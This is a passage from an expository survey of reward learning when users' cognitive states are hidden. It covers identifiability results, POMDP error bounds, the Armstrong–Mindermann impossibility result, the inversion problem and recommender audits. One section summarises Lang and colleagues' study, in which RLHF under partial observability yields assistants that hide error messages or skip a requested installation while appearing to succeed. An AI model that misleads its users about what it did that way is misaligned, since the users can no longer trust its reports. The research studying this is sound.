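| Late openings in a row | State never changes (λ = 1) | State usually persists (λ = 0.8) | State starts afresh (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.995 | 0.949 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.99996 | 0.952 | 0.80 |

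If the state never changes, each late opening multiplies the odds of tiredness by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and the odds keep growing. Ten late openings in a row would be unusual even for someone permanently tired, but a typical run of eight late and two early openings still gives a 0.997 probability of tiredness.

If the state starts afresh every evening, earlier evenings are irrelevant. Even if the service stored ten years of opening times, its estimate after tonight's late opening would still be 0.8.

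With λ = 0.8, the probability levels off at about 0.95, however long the run of late openings. At that level, the 20% chance each night that yesterday's state no longer applies lowers the probability as much as the next late opening raises it. One early opening after a very long run of late ones brings it down to about 0.68. If tiredness never changed, an early opening after ten late ones would leave the probability above 0.999.

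Observations from the evenings after a rating help in interpreting it. If the user opened the app late on a great many evenings both before and after the rating, the probability that they were tired when they gave it rises from 0.95 to about 0.99, but does not reach 1.

Long histories therefore reveal lasting traits, such as a taste for horror films, better than passing states. To infer a passing state, the service needs more signals from the same evening. Suppose it had a second signal that was as informative as the opening time and independent of it given whether the user is tired. If both signals indicated tiredness, the probability that the user is tired would be 0.91, even if the user's state each night were independent of earlier nights.

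### How much data identifies the model

So far we have treated the figures 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3 and the value of λ as known. In practice, the service has to estimate them from records that don't include tiredness.

If tiredness on one evening does not depend on earlier evenings, opening times alone cannot identify these figures. The only usable information in the records is that the user opens the app late on 60% of evenings. A user who is tired on half of all evenings, and opens the app late on 90% of tired evenings and 30% of rested ones, would produce the same records.

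More signals from the same evening can solve the problem. In a *latent-class model*, each case belongs to one of r hidden classes, and the observed signals are independent of one another once the class is fixed. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, base their analysis of such models on a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal about three signals. For each signal j, one writes a matrix with a row for each class, containing the probabilities of the signal's values in that class. Its Kruskal rank $I_j$ is the largest number k such that every set of k rows is linearly independent. The data identify the model, apart from the names of the classes, if every class actually occurs and

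$$I_1 + I_2 + I_3 \ge 2r + 2$$

With two classes, the ranks have to add up to 6, so each signal needs rank 2, which means its distribution must differ between tired and rested evenings. The opening time, whether the user abandons the first video, and whether they turn the subtitles on might be enough. Two signals with two values each are too few, because they yield three independent frequencies and the model has five unknowns (the share of tired evenings and two probabilities for each signal). Three such signals yield seven frequencies for seven unknowns.

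With more classes, one can combine signals into three groups and treat each group as a single signal. A group of k two-valued signals has $2^k$ possible outcomes, so it can have rank r if $2^k \ge r$. Two such groups and one extra signal reach the required total of 2r + 2. Eight classes would usually need seven two-valued signals. Allman and colleagues show that the required number grows in proportion to $\log_2 r$.

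Counting unknowns is not always reliable, though. Allman and colleagues cite the statistician Leo Goodman's example of a model with three classes and four two-valued signals. The model has 14 unknowns and the data supply 15 independent frequencies, yet infinitely many sets of values fit the data equally well.

Allman and colleagues call their kind of result *generic* identifiability because it can fail for exceptional parameter values that together have zero volume in the space of all values. Two assumptions matter more in practice. The number of classes must be known in advance, and nobody knows how many cognitive states a user has. The signals must also be independent within each class. A late dinner might violate this by delaying the opening and making the user more likely to abandon a video, even if the user is no more tired than usual. The result also doesn't label the classes, so the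 data may show that there are two kinds of evening without showing which kind is the tired one.

Repeated observations over time can take the place of extra signals. In a *hidden Markov model*, the hidden state changes from step to step as a Markov chain, and each observation depends only on the hidden state at that step. Given the hidden state on the middle of three evenings, the three opening times are independent, so Allman and colleagues can apply Kruskal's theorem here too. With λ = 0.8, a user who is tired tonight opens late tomorrow with probability 0.76, and one who is rested tonight does so with probability 0.36. The same probabilities hold for the previous evening. Each evening's opening time therefore gives information about the hidden state on the middle evening, and the frequencies of the eight possible patterns over three evenings identify all four figures in the model, including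 λ. Estimating those frequencies accurately takes many users or a long record. If tiredness is independent from one evening to the next, both probabilities become 0.60 and the neighbouring evenings provide no information about the middle one.

With λ = 0.8, three-evening patterns are enough to identify the model, but even an endless run of late openings raises the probability that the user is tired tonight to only 95%.

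Recommendations make a user's cognitive state harder to identify, because what the user sees today can change that state tomorrow. Hu and Shum (2012), in *Nonparametric identification of dynamic models with unobserved state variables*, study economic models in which a hidden state $X^*_t$ can depend on its own previous value and on the previous value of $W_t$, an observed variable that combines a person's choices and circumstances. In one of their examples, $W_t$ contains the brand a consumer buys and the number of advertisements they have seen, and $X^*_t$ is what they currently believe about each brand.

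Hu and Shum prove that five consecutive periods of W identify the joint transition probabilities of W and X\*, and that four are enough if these probabilities stay the same over time. As in latent-class models, the observations must vary enough with the hidden state. When all variables take finitely many values, this means that certain matrices linking the hidden state to observations in neighbouring periods must have full rank. An analyst could then learn how advertisements tend to change beliefs in the population but still be unsure what a particular customer believes today.

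### From errors in beliefs to errors in rewards

A developer who accepts that θ is hidden can give the reward model a belief state as input. That belief comes from an estimated model, so it will contain errors that affect the rewards. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, work out how large this effect can be.

Their model is a POMDP with finitely many hidden states, observations and actions. The hidden state z can stand for a user's beliefs, goals or mood, and the observations for kinds of message or click. The system estimates the transition and observation probabilities, then computes a belief $b_t$ after each step by Bayes' rule. The reward of an action is its average over the hidden states:

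$$r_b(b_t, a) = \sum_z b_t(z)\, r(z, a)$$

People compare pairs of whole trajectories, and the developer uses the Bradley-Terry model to fit the reward function to their choices. Zolnouri and Cayci argue that a reward model based only on the current observation is too crude, because two histories can end in the same observation but justify different beliefs about the hidden state.

Their first bound concerns the beliefs. Let $\delta_P$ and $\delta_O$ be the errors in the estimated parameters of the transition and observation models. The expected distance between the estimated belief and the correct one after t steps is then at most

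$$\frac{1-\alpha^t}{1-\alpha}\; B\left(\delta_O + \frac{3 - 2\kappa_O}{2}\,\delta_P\right), \qquad \alpha = (1-\kappa_P)(4 - 3\kappa_O)$$

where B limits the size of the features in both models. The *Dobrushin coefficients* $\kappa_P$ and $\kappa_O$ measure overlap. If any two hidden states lead to nearly the same distribution over next states, $\kappa_P$ is close to 1, and $\kappa_O$ is the same measure for observations. The bound requires α < 1. Old errors then fade quickly enough that the new errors added at each step do not build up indefinitely.

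For the video service, $\kappa_O$ is 0.5 and $1-\kappa_P$ equals λ, so α = 2.5λ. With λ = 0.2, α is 0.5, and the average belief error is at most $2B(\delta_O + \delta_P)$. With λ = 0.8, α is 2 and the guarantee does not apply. The guarantee covers this example only if λ is below 0.4, so tiredness has to fade quickly. It does not cover lasting traits, which long histories reveal best. The condition α < 1 is sufficient but not necessary, so beliefs about lasting traits may still be accurate. Zolnouri and Cayci describe the condition as potentially conservative when hidden states change slowly or almost deterministically.

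The second bound carries the belief error over to the reward. Suppose that the reward is linear in d known features, with an unknown vector of weights μ. Let N be the number of comparisons, T the length of a trajectory, and $\epsilon_b$ a bound on the average belief error along each trajectory. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the error in the estimated weights is at most of the order

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\rho\sqrt{N}} \;+\; \frac{T\epsilon_b}{\sqrt{\zeta}} \;+\; \sqrt{\zeta}$$

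The bound counts an error in the weights more heavily when the comparisons contain more information about those weights. The term with N is the usual statistical error, which shrinks as people make more comparisons. The number ζ stabilises the estimate when the comparisons contain little information about some weights. With the ζ that Zolnouri and Cayci choose, the last two terms are both proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon_b}$, so reducing the belief error to a quarter halves them. Further comparisons do not directly reduce these terms, so after roughly $1/\epsilon_b$ comparisons, a better model of the user improves the guarantee more than extra comparisons do.

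The guarantee can be very weak for long interactions because the constant ρ shrinks exponentially with the largest total reward the model allows for a trajectory. If that total is 1, ρ is about 0.1. If it is 5, ρ is about 0.00005, and the statistical term is about 2,000 times larger for the same number of comparisons.

Zolnouri and Cayci also show how to estimate the POMDP from records without labels for the hidden states, using a version of the expectation-maximisation algorithm. Their proof requires a starting estimate close to the truth, and it assumes, rather than establishes, that the observations identify the parameters locally. The analysis also assumes that the true model belongs to the chosen family. It compares the correct and estimated beliefs on the same recorded actions, so it does not account for how a policy trained on the wrong beliefs would change later interactions. The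 experiments use synthetic data.

For first-person feedback, the model's most doubtful assumption is that the probability of a choice depends on rewards averaged over the correct belief, as if the user knew no more about their own state than an ideal observer of the records would. Users usually know whether they are tired. Suppose the video service asks its user to choose between the clip and the documentary after a late opening, when the correct belief that the user is tired is 0.8. The average reward is 0.8 for the clip and 0.6 for the documentary, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the user picks the clip 55% of the time. But a tired user picks it 73% of the time and a rested one 5%, so the overall rate is 59%. Even with accurate beliefs, the service would be fitting its rewards to the wrong model of choice.

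## From a cognitive state to what the person wants

If the video service could read its user's θ perfectly at every moment, it could match each piece of feedback to the cognitive state behind it and, with enough feedback, learn $R_\theta$ for every θ that occurs. It would then know how the user scores each video when tired and when rested, but it might still not know what the user wants.

The function $R_\theta$ that a reward-learning method produces mixes preferences with beliefs and appetites, and it depends on the kind of feedback. A tired user might click on every short clip and then give each one two stars, so a method that learns from clicks and one that learns from stars would produce different functions for the same θ. The observability assumption therefore lets us recover, at most, *expressed evaluations*, meaning how a person in a given state judges outcomes through a given kind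 of feedback.

Knowing these evaluations for every θ doesn't settle which of them to trust. In the example of Bob, most readers will discount what he says once he has become a conspiracy theorist. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. For instance, Bob might hate exercise until someone gets him started.

### One policy, many rewards

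Inferring what a person wants from their behaviour requires knowing how well they pursue their goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an observer can't learn this from behaviour alone, even if the observer can predict what the person would do in every state.

Such an observer knows the person's policy π and tries to split it into two parts. One is a reward function R, which gives each action in each state a value between −1 and 1. The other is a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy and so contains all of the person's reasoning, mistakes included. A pair fits the behaviour if

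$$p(R) = \pi$$

Every reward function fits the policy π when paired with some planner, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs π. More observations can't help identify the right reward function, since the observer already knows π completely.

Suppose the video service knows when its user is tired, and the user always picks the clip when tired and the documentary when rested. At least three explanations fit:

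| What the user wants | How the user decides | Tired | Rested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clip when tired, the documentary when rested | Takes the video they want more | Clip | Documentary |
| The documentary every evening | Takes the video they want more when rested, and the shorter one when tired | Clip | Documentary |
| The documentary when tired, the clip when rested | Takes the video they want less | Clip | Documentary |

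The first two are both ordinary views of a person, but they imply opposite choices on evenings when the person is tired. The service should offer the clip if the first is right and keep it off the screen if the second is right.

The *regret* of a policy is how far its return falls short of the best possible return. For any policy, its regret under R and its regret under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst returns under R, so at least one of them is half that gap or more. If the service can't rule out −R, any policy it follows could therefore have a regret that large.

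The third explanation looks contrived, and one might hope to discard such cases by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the pair. Anyone who has a fitting pair can obtain π by running the planner on the reward function, which takes one short step. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than π itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum, because each needs only π and a few extra lines of code:

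- a planner that outputs π whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for everything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

The person wants nothing on the first account, never makes a mistake on the second, and makes only mistakes on the third.

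Simplicity also fails to distinguish a realistic pair from one with the opposite reward function. If (p, R) fits, so does the pair made of −R and a planner that flips the sign of its input before applying p. The sign flip adds roughly one instruction to the program, so a preference for short programs gives nearly equal weight to a person's reward function and its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any realistic pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate, and why it affects what they will pay for wine less. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds, so a description of π leaves many of these details open. The mirror-image problem doesn't depend on this conjecture. Both complexity results assume a reasonable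 programming language, since one could design a language in which the correct pair has a one-character name. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

A *normative assumption* does help. This is a premise about which rewards are plausible or what counts as reasonable behaviour, and observation alone can't provide it. The Bradley-Terry model assumes, for example, that people choose better options more often. That excludes the third explanation in the table, but it also excludes the second, which may be true, and a reward model fitted this way would record a taste for clips on tired evenings. Other researchers assume particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and estimate their strength together with the person's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational,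 and infer that people must share normative assumptions.

### Choices people would rather not have made

The second explanation in the table is an example of what *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) calls an inversion problem, in which the goal involves a mental state that behavioural data don't measure directly. The paper imagines a smart pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner used to buy only small bags of Doritos, knowing that any open bag would soon be empty. The pantry detects that the bags are emptying and orders bigger ones. It predicts what the owner will eat very well, and more data would improve its predictions further, but wouldn't show that the owner wishes the bags were smaller. Inferring that wish requires a model of how mental states lead to behaviour, just as turning sonar echoes into distances requires the physics of sound in water.

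Their example of an algorithm trained on radiologists' diagnoses involves both a hidden θ and the gap between θ and what one wants to know. Some studies suggest that errors are up to 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. Kleinberg et al. know of no algorithm for automating medical judgements that accounts for fatigue, and the training data typically don't include the hours worked. Recording those hours would help infer θ, and the algorithm could then predict how a fresh radiologist and a tired one would each read the same X-ray. Someone would still have to decide that the fresh radiologist's reading is closer to the expert judgement they want. Fresh radiologists also make mistakes, such as expecting a positive X-ray after several negative ones.

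They cite an audit of Facebook as evidence that the problem occurs at scale. The ranking algorithm placed posts by friends of another race or religion lower, even after the auditors accounted for the user's interest in the content. Users said they valued the two groups' posts about equally. The auditors found no such pattern in friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. So the ranking algorithm apparently learned from quick, automatic choices that differ systematically from considered ones.

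Kleinberg et al. define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and they doubt that anyone can measure "true" preferences. Their definition is a normative assumption. It is plausible for Doritos, but they accept that automatic choices are often good and sometimes better than deliberate ones.

A mathematical version of the problem comes from Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. Their user consists of two decision-makers. System 2 is thoughtful, and its preferences count as the user's own. System 1 is impulsive and sometimes moves on to the next item before system 2 can object. Four numbers describe a session:

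- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item to system 2 while it remains interested;
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time;
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 remains interested;
- p is the probability that an item makes system 1 carry on to the next one, which the paper calls *moreishness*.

If the user opens the app at all, the expected utility S and the expected number of items T are

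$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the items watched until system 2 is satisfied. The second covers the items the user still watches after that, each of which gives no value and loses the user W.

Suppose W = 1 and $\bar v$ = 4. A feed with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 gives an average session of 6 items and a utility of 14. If we swap the two probabilities, so that q = 0.5 and p = 0.8, the average stays at 6 items but the utility falls to 2. The swap leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, because the length is the sum of two independent waiting times, one governed by q and the other by p. So we can't tell which of the two feeds the user has, even with unlimited data on session lengths.

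A platform that experiments with its content can run into the same difficulty. With q = 0.8 and $\bar v$ = 4, raising p from 0 to about 0.94 lengthens the average session from 5 items to 20 but lowers the user's utility from 15 to 0. Raising p any further makes the user quit, because system 2 decides whether to open the app and foresees what system 1 will do. The platform therefore sees engagement rise steadily and then suddenly drop to zero.

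In this model, therefore, repeated visits show that a user expects to gain something from the app, though perhaps very little. Session length doesn't show this. Engagement is also a reasonable guide to what the user wants if no content is very moreish and all content has roughly equal value. Low moreishness isn't enough, because a user may spend longer on a series of instructional videos than on one short video that would have answered the question.

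Asking users after each session how satisfied they were would distinguish the two feeds in the example. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that average utility eventually rises with session length if q is greater than p and eventually falls if p is greater than q. A platform that could observe which system made each decision could also estimate p directly. Either way, the conclusion about what the user wants depends on assuming that system 2's preferences are the user's real preferences.

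### Judging from a mistaken belief

Beliefs can hide preferences just as appetites can. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. He has been betting confidently, and she calls his bet with a very strong hand. She may want the money and conclude from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and conclude from his confidence that he will. These reward functions are exact opposites, but both are consistent with the call, so we can't tell from it what she wants without knowing what she believes.

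Lang and colleagues ask how much feedback reveals when the developer does know the evaluator's beliefs. Their evaluator sees only a sequence of observations o, and assigns a probability B(s | o) to each sequence of states s that might have produced it. If G(s) is the return the evaluator would give to s if they saw everything, they judge o by its average return,

$$(\mathbf{B}G)(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

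and choose between two observation sequences by the Bradley-Terry rule applied to these averages.

Suppose a software installation looks the same to the user whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. The user would value a successful installation at 10 with the messages left on and at 0 with them suppressed, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant suppressed them. They therefore value what they see at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and a standard reward model would give both versions a 9. That score accurately records the user's expressed evaluation, and the system might have complete information about the user's θ, including the 10%. But the user would still object to the version with suppressed messages if they knew about it.

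Modelling the belief correctly may not be enough either. The feedback determines only the average, and values of 8 and 18 also give 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 18 = 9. With those values, an assistant should suppress error messages whenever it can.

A second situation can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the user is less trusting there, puts the chance of suppression at 50%, and judges the result at 5. If the same two values apply in both situations and the rewards for everything else are known, the two averages allow only 10 and 0. Lang and colleagues state the general condition using two matrices, the belief matrix **B** and a matrix Γ that adds up the rewards of individual states to give the return of a sequence. Feedback determines the return function, apart from an added constant, exactly when

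$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma = \{0\}$$

The kernel of **B** contains every change to the returns that leaves all the evaluator's averages unchanged. The image of Γ contains the changes that rewards for individual states could produce. Any nonzero change in both sets does not affect the feedback, but it may alter which policy is best.

Such a change exists in the paper's version of the installation example, but not in another example involving the Python package NumPy. There the assistant can install the package with a silent log, install it with a long log that the user would rather not see, or skip the installation, which also leaves the log silent. Lang and colleagues simulated evaluators with the same values but different beliefs about what a silent log meant. When the evaluator was 90% confident that a silent log meant the assistant had installed the package, standard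 RLHF produced an assistant that skipped the installation. When the evaluator was only 10% confident, standard RLHF produced an assistant that installed the package with the long log. Installing the package silently was best in both cases, and a method that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found that policy both times.

They tried the same method in two settings of the other example. It failed in one, and they attribute its success in the other to luck. They also prove that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. The size of the errors in the returns depends on how close **B** is to leaving an ambiguity. In practice, nobody has a complete table of an evaluator's beliefs.

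Beliefs about an assistant's abilities can change preferences in much the same way, except that the person is uncertain about what will happen rather than about what happened out of view. Suppose two programmers must each choose between letting an assistant rewrite a module and accepting a small patch. Both value the patch at 3, a successful rewrite at 10 and a failed one at −5. The first thinks the rewrite has a 30% chance of success, so its expected value is −0.5 and she chooses the patch. The second thinks the chance is 90%, so the expected value is 8.5 and he chooses the rewrite. If the true chance is 90%, a reward model trained on the first programmer's choices will steer the assistant away from rewrites that she would probably have been glad to have.

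### Anchoring value to one trusted signal

It may still be possible to recover preferences by making further assumptions. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) do this in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, using a single signal, the *anchor*, whose meaning they assume they know. They study Twitter notifications that recommend tweets. A hidden variable V is 1 if the user values the notification and 0 otherwise. The observed behaviours include clicking, replying, retweeting and lingering. The anchor is the "See less often" button, and they assume that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

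This addresses a weakness of the latent-class models described earlier, which can separate two hidden classes without showing which is which. Here the anchor says which class is the unwanted one. The method makes three assumptions about it:

- whatever else the user did, the chance of pressing the button differs between valued and unvalued notifications;
- the button comes last, so no other behaviour depends on it;
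- once the user has pressed it, the actions that led up to the press reveal nothing more about V.

Since only unvalued notifications receive presses, the share of unvalued notifications among those with some behaviour b, such as a click, is

$$P(V=0 \mid b) = \frac{P(\text{press} \mid b)}{P(\text{press} \mid b, V=0)}$$

The numerator comes directly from the records, but the denominator requires a model of how the button relates to other behaviour, and a mistake in that model can reverse the conclusion. Suppose users press the button on 1.4% of the notifications they have clicked on, and on 2% of all unvalued ones. If clicking had no effect on pressing, 70% of clicked notifications would be unvalued, and a click would look like a sign that the user did not value the notification. But people often click to find out what a tweet is about before they reject it. If they press the button on 4%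 of the unvalued notifications they have clicked on, only 35% of clicked notifications are unvalued.

Milli and colleagues ran into this problem. When their model left out the link from clicking and opening to the button, it estimated the probability of value after a click at 0.32, below the 0.5 they had assumed for notifications overall. Including the link raised the estimate to 0.65, and a reply raised it to 0.93. In a simpler model, which treated all behaviours as independent given V, most of the estimated probabilities were negative.

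Some of the inputs are rough guesses. Milli and colleagues estimated how often people click on valued and unvalued notifications by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the others, and that value alone explained the difference in behaviour. They acknowledge that an algorithm trained to attract clicks may raise clicks for other reasons. In their published check, they looked at whether the results had a sensible pattern, such as a retweet counting for more than a click. They recommend also comparing the estimates with what users say they value.

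The choice of anchor is also a normative assumption. Milli and colleagues decided against treating a "favourite" as proof of value, because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. "See less often" records only what the user rejects at the time, so it misses later regret. Suppose people compulsively read notifications about celebrity gossip and regret it only the next morning, so they press the button on 0.2% of those they open. If the model still assumes a press rate of 4% for unvalued notifications, it will estimate that people value 95% of the gossip notifications they open.

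## What a recommender's records reveal about a user

Carroll and colleagues find θ = f(s) most reasonable for recommenders. Whether a recommender's records are good enough depends on which part of θ one wants to infer.

### What goes into the observed state

A recommender typically logs which items it showed, which ones the user opened and how long the user stayed on each (the *dwell time*). It also logs likes, comments, shares and dislikes, along with the time, the device and a rough location. The system also tries to predict some of these signals. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including replying, retweeting and lingering for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025).

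Recommenders usually compress the logs into a *user representation*, a list of numbers that summarises the person. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes an influential early design. The network turned each of a user's 50 most recent videos into a vector of 256 numbers and averaged the vectors. It did the same with recent searches, then added features such as region, device, age and gender. Averaging discards order, so someone who moved from comedies to documentaries over an evening gets the same average as someone who watched the same videos in reverse. Many later systems avoid this particular loss by processing the sequence in order.

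No representation can recover what the service never recorded, such as a film watched on a rival service, bad news that arrived by phone, or the reason someone closed the app. The service may not even know who is watching. If a parent and a child share an account, the average of their viewing may fall between cartoons and crime dramas and describe neither of them.

Privacy rules can create a similar problem by preventing a service from linking sessions to a person. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models a recommender that knows how common each type of user is and what each type likes, but not which type has just arrived. The user leaves after the first recommendation they dislike. One example has two equally common types of user and two categories of content. One type likes the first category 95% of the time and the second 79%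 of the time. The other type likes the first category 10% of the time and the second 81% of the time.

If the user likes an item from the second, broadly popular category, the probability that they belong to the first type falls only from 50% to 49%. A like for the first, more divisive category raises it to 90%. A service that sticks to broadly popular content therefore gets almost no information about who is watching. In this example, the divisive category also gets more likes per session on average, 9.55 against 4.01, although users of the second type usually leave at once. The model is theoretical and assumes that the user's type stays the same throughout the session, which may not hold when people share a television and pass the remote control around.

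### Lasting traits

The best-known evidence that records reveal traits comes from Facebook Likes. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) reports a study of more than 58,000 volunteers. The study compressed each person's Likes into 100 numbers and used these to predict what people had reported about themselves. Given one Democrat and one Republican picked at random, the model could tell which was which 85% of the time. For openness, a personality trait, its predictions correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.43, compared with only about 0.55 between two sittings of the questionnaire itself.

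Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) compared such predictions with human judgement in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*. The 86,220 volunteers in the study had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. Predictions from Likes correlated with the volunteers' own answers at 0.56 on average, and their friends' judgements at 0.49. The model needed about 10 Likes to match a colleague's accuracy and about 300 to match a spouse's.

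These results support Carroll and colleagues' view that many aspects of a person can be recovered from a rich record. But they are far from showing that θ = f(s), because a correlation of 0.56 leaves many people with similar Likes and different personalities. However, a recommender only has to predict users' reactions to its own items, not their personalities, and past reactions to similar items are more direct evidence of those reactions than Likes are of openness.

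The accounts people follow also reflect their values, though only loosely. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American X users about their personal values, such as tradition and caring. They measured how often posts from the accounts each person followed expressed those values. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.302.

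### Moods

Kosinski and colleagues predicted life satisfaction much less accurately, with a correlation of only 0.17. They suggest that the questionnaire reflects the respondent's mood that day, while Likes accumulate over a longer period and can at best reveal long-term happiness.

Phones record far more of a person's day than a video service does, and early attempts to infer mood from phone data looked promising. *MoodScope* (LiKamWa, Liu and colleagues, 2013) followed 32 people for two months and estimated each person's daily average mood from their calls, messages, app use, browsing and location. The model was right 66% of the time when trained on other people's data and 93% of the time when trained on two months of the person's own.

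Asselbergs, Ruwaard and colleagues (2016) tried a similar approach with 27 Dutch students over six weeks, in *Mobile Phone-Based Unobtrusive Ecological Momentary Assessment of Day-to-Day Mood*. Their personal models predicted between 55% and 76% of mood scores correctly. Simple benchmarks that ignored the phone logs, including one that always predicted the student's average mood, did significantly better.

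Most people's moods stay near their own average most of the time, so a model can score well by learning that average, which is a trait, without detecting any change. To distinguish tonight's mood from last night's, a recommender has to predict mood better than the average does, usually with less information than these phones collected. Both studies were small, so they don't rule out mood detection from other signals, but they give little reason to expect it from viewing logs.

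### Rating the same film twice

People don't always give the same film the same rating, so either their tastes change or their ratings don't report those tastes faithfully, or both. In *I Like It... I Like It Not*, Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) asked 118 people to rate the same 100 films on a five-star scale in three sessions, with at least a day between the first and second and at least 15 days between the second and third. The typical difference between two ratings of the same film, measured as a root-mean-square error, ranged from about 0.56 to 0.82 stars depending on the comparison. People were more consistent about films they loved or hated than about those in the middle.

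This sets a limit on any prediction from a state that stays the same between sessions. Suppose each rating is a fixed value v plus an independent error with variance σ². Two ratings of the same film then differ by

$$(v + e_1) - (v + e_2) = e_1 - e_2, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(e_1 - e_2) = 2\sigma^2$$

If D is the root-mean-square difference between sessions, even a system given the exact value of v would have an error of D/√2. The lowest measured value, 0.56, gives a limit of about 0.4 stars. If people remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, the errors were not independent and the true limit is higher.

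We can't tell from the study how much of the error comes from a change in θ. Someone may rate a sad film lower on a bad day. That would count against θ = f(s), and a system that could detect bad days would predict the rating better. Or they may hesitate between three and four stars and pick one at random. Knowing their mood wouldn't help predict that choice, so it doesn't count against θ = f(s).

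In a follow-up, *Rate It Again* (2009), Amatriain and colleagues asked people to rate some films again and used the repeated ratings to clean the data, which reduced prediction error by up to 14%. This makes sense when the aim is to learn settled tastes, but if some of the inconsistent ratings came from changes of mood, cleaning also removes evidence about those moods.

### Engagement and what users say they value

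People often engage with things they don't like. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Mineiro and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of online news in which readers clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time. An earlier workshop paper, *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues), cites laboratory studies of news reading and Spotify listening in which users disliked half of what they had clicked on. Dwell time is also an imperfect signal, because it depends partly on a page's length, topic and readability.

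The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, first released as a 2023 preprint, measured the gap on a live platform. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and, for each one, said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

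In the survey answers, the algorithm's tweets did slightly better overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. Its political tweets did worse, by 0.18 standard deviations, and participants judged their authors much angrier, by 0.75. Yet Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based timeline. A reward model fitted to time spent would score the algorithm's choices much higher than the chronological ones, while one fitted to these survey answers would score them only slightly higher overall and lower for political tweets.

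Milli and colleagues then built a timeline for each participant from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that the participant said they most wanted to see. These timelines were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because they contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. Stated preferences therefore have biases of their own. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and answering questions about twenty tweets may have tired participants.

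The audit's finding is evidence against treating engagement as approval, but it doesn't show how much Twitter's records could reveal about a user. The audit compares averages across two timelines, so it does not measure how well one user's log predicts that user's answers. The records might contain enough to predict what people say they want, even though the algorithm used them to predict something else.

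Epstein and colleagues give a reason to think that the records do contain more. X's algorithm tended to promote posts expressing values that the user ranked low, with an average correlation of −0.150 between the user's values and the values it promoted. But the users' own actions differed in how well they matched their values:

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.408 | 0.284 |
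| Liking | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Replying | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People often reply to argue, so a recommender could treat reposts as better evidence of values than replies. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement, but Twitter's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The figures on user actions come from only 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues have not tested whether replies cause the algorithm to promote unwelcome posts.

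### Asking users directly

A service can also survey its users. According to Milli and colleagues, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed at a workshop that many platforms already train models to predict answers to questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and use the predictions in ranking. The experts also agreed that this can improve user retention. Ranking still relies mostly on engagement, partly because survey answers are much rarer than clicks.

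A user's actual survey answer adds information to the observed state s, but a predicted answer doesn't, because the prediction is a function g(s) of the records. If s is the same on an evening when the user is tired and one when the user is rested, g(s) is the same too. Predicting survey answers can bring the system closer to the evaluations users give when asked, but it can't reveal a mood that the records don't reflect. To learn the mood, the service would have to ask before choosing that evening's video, and users would soon tire of the question.

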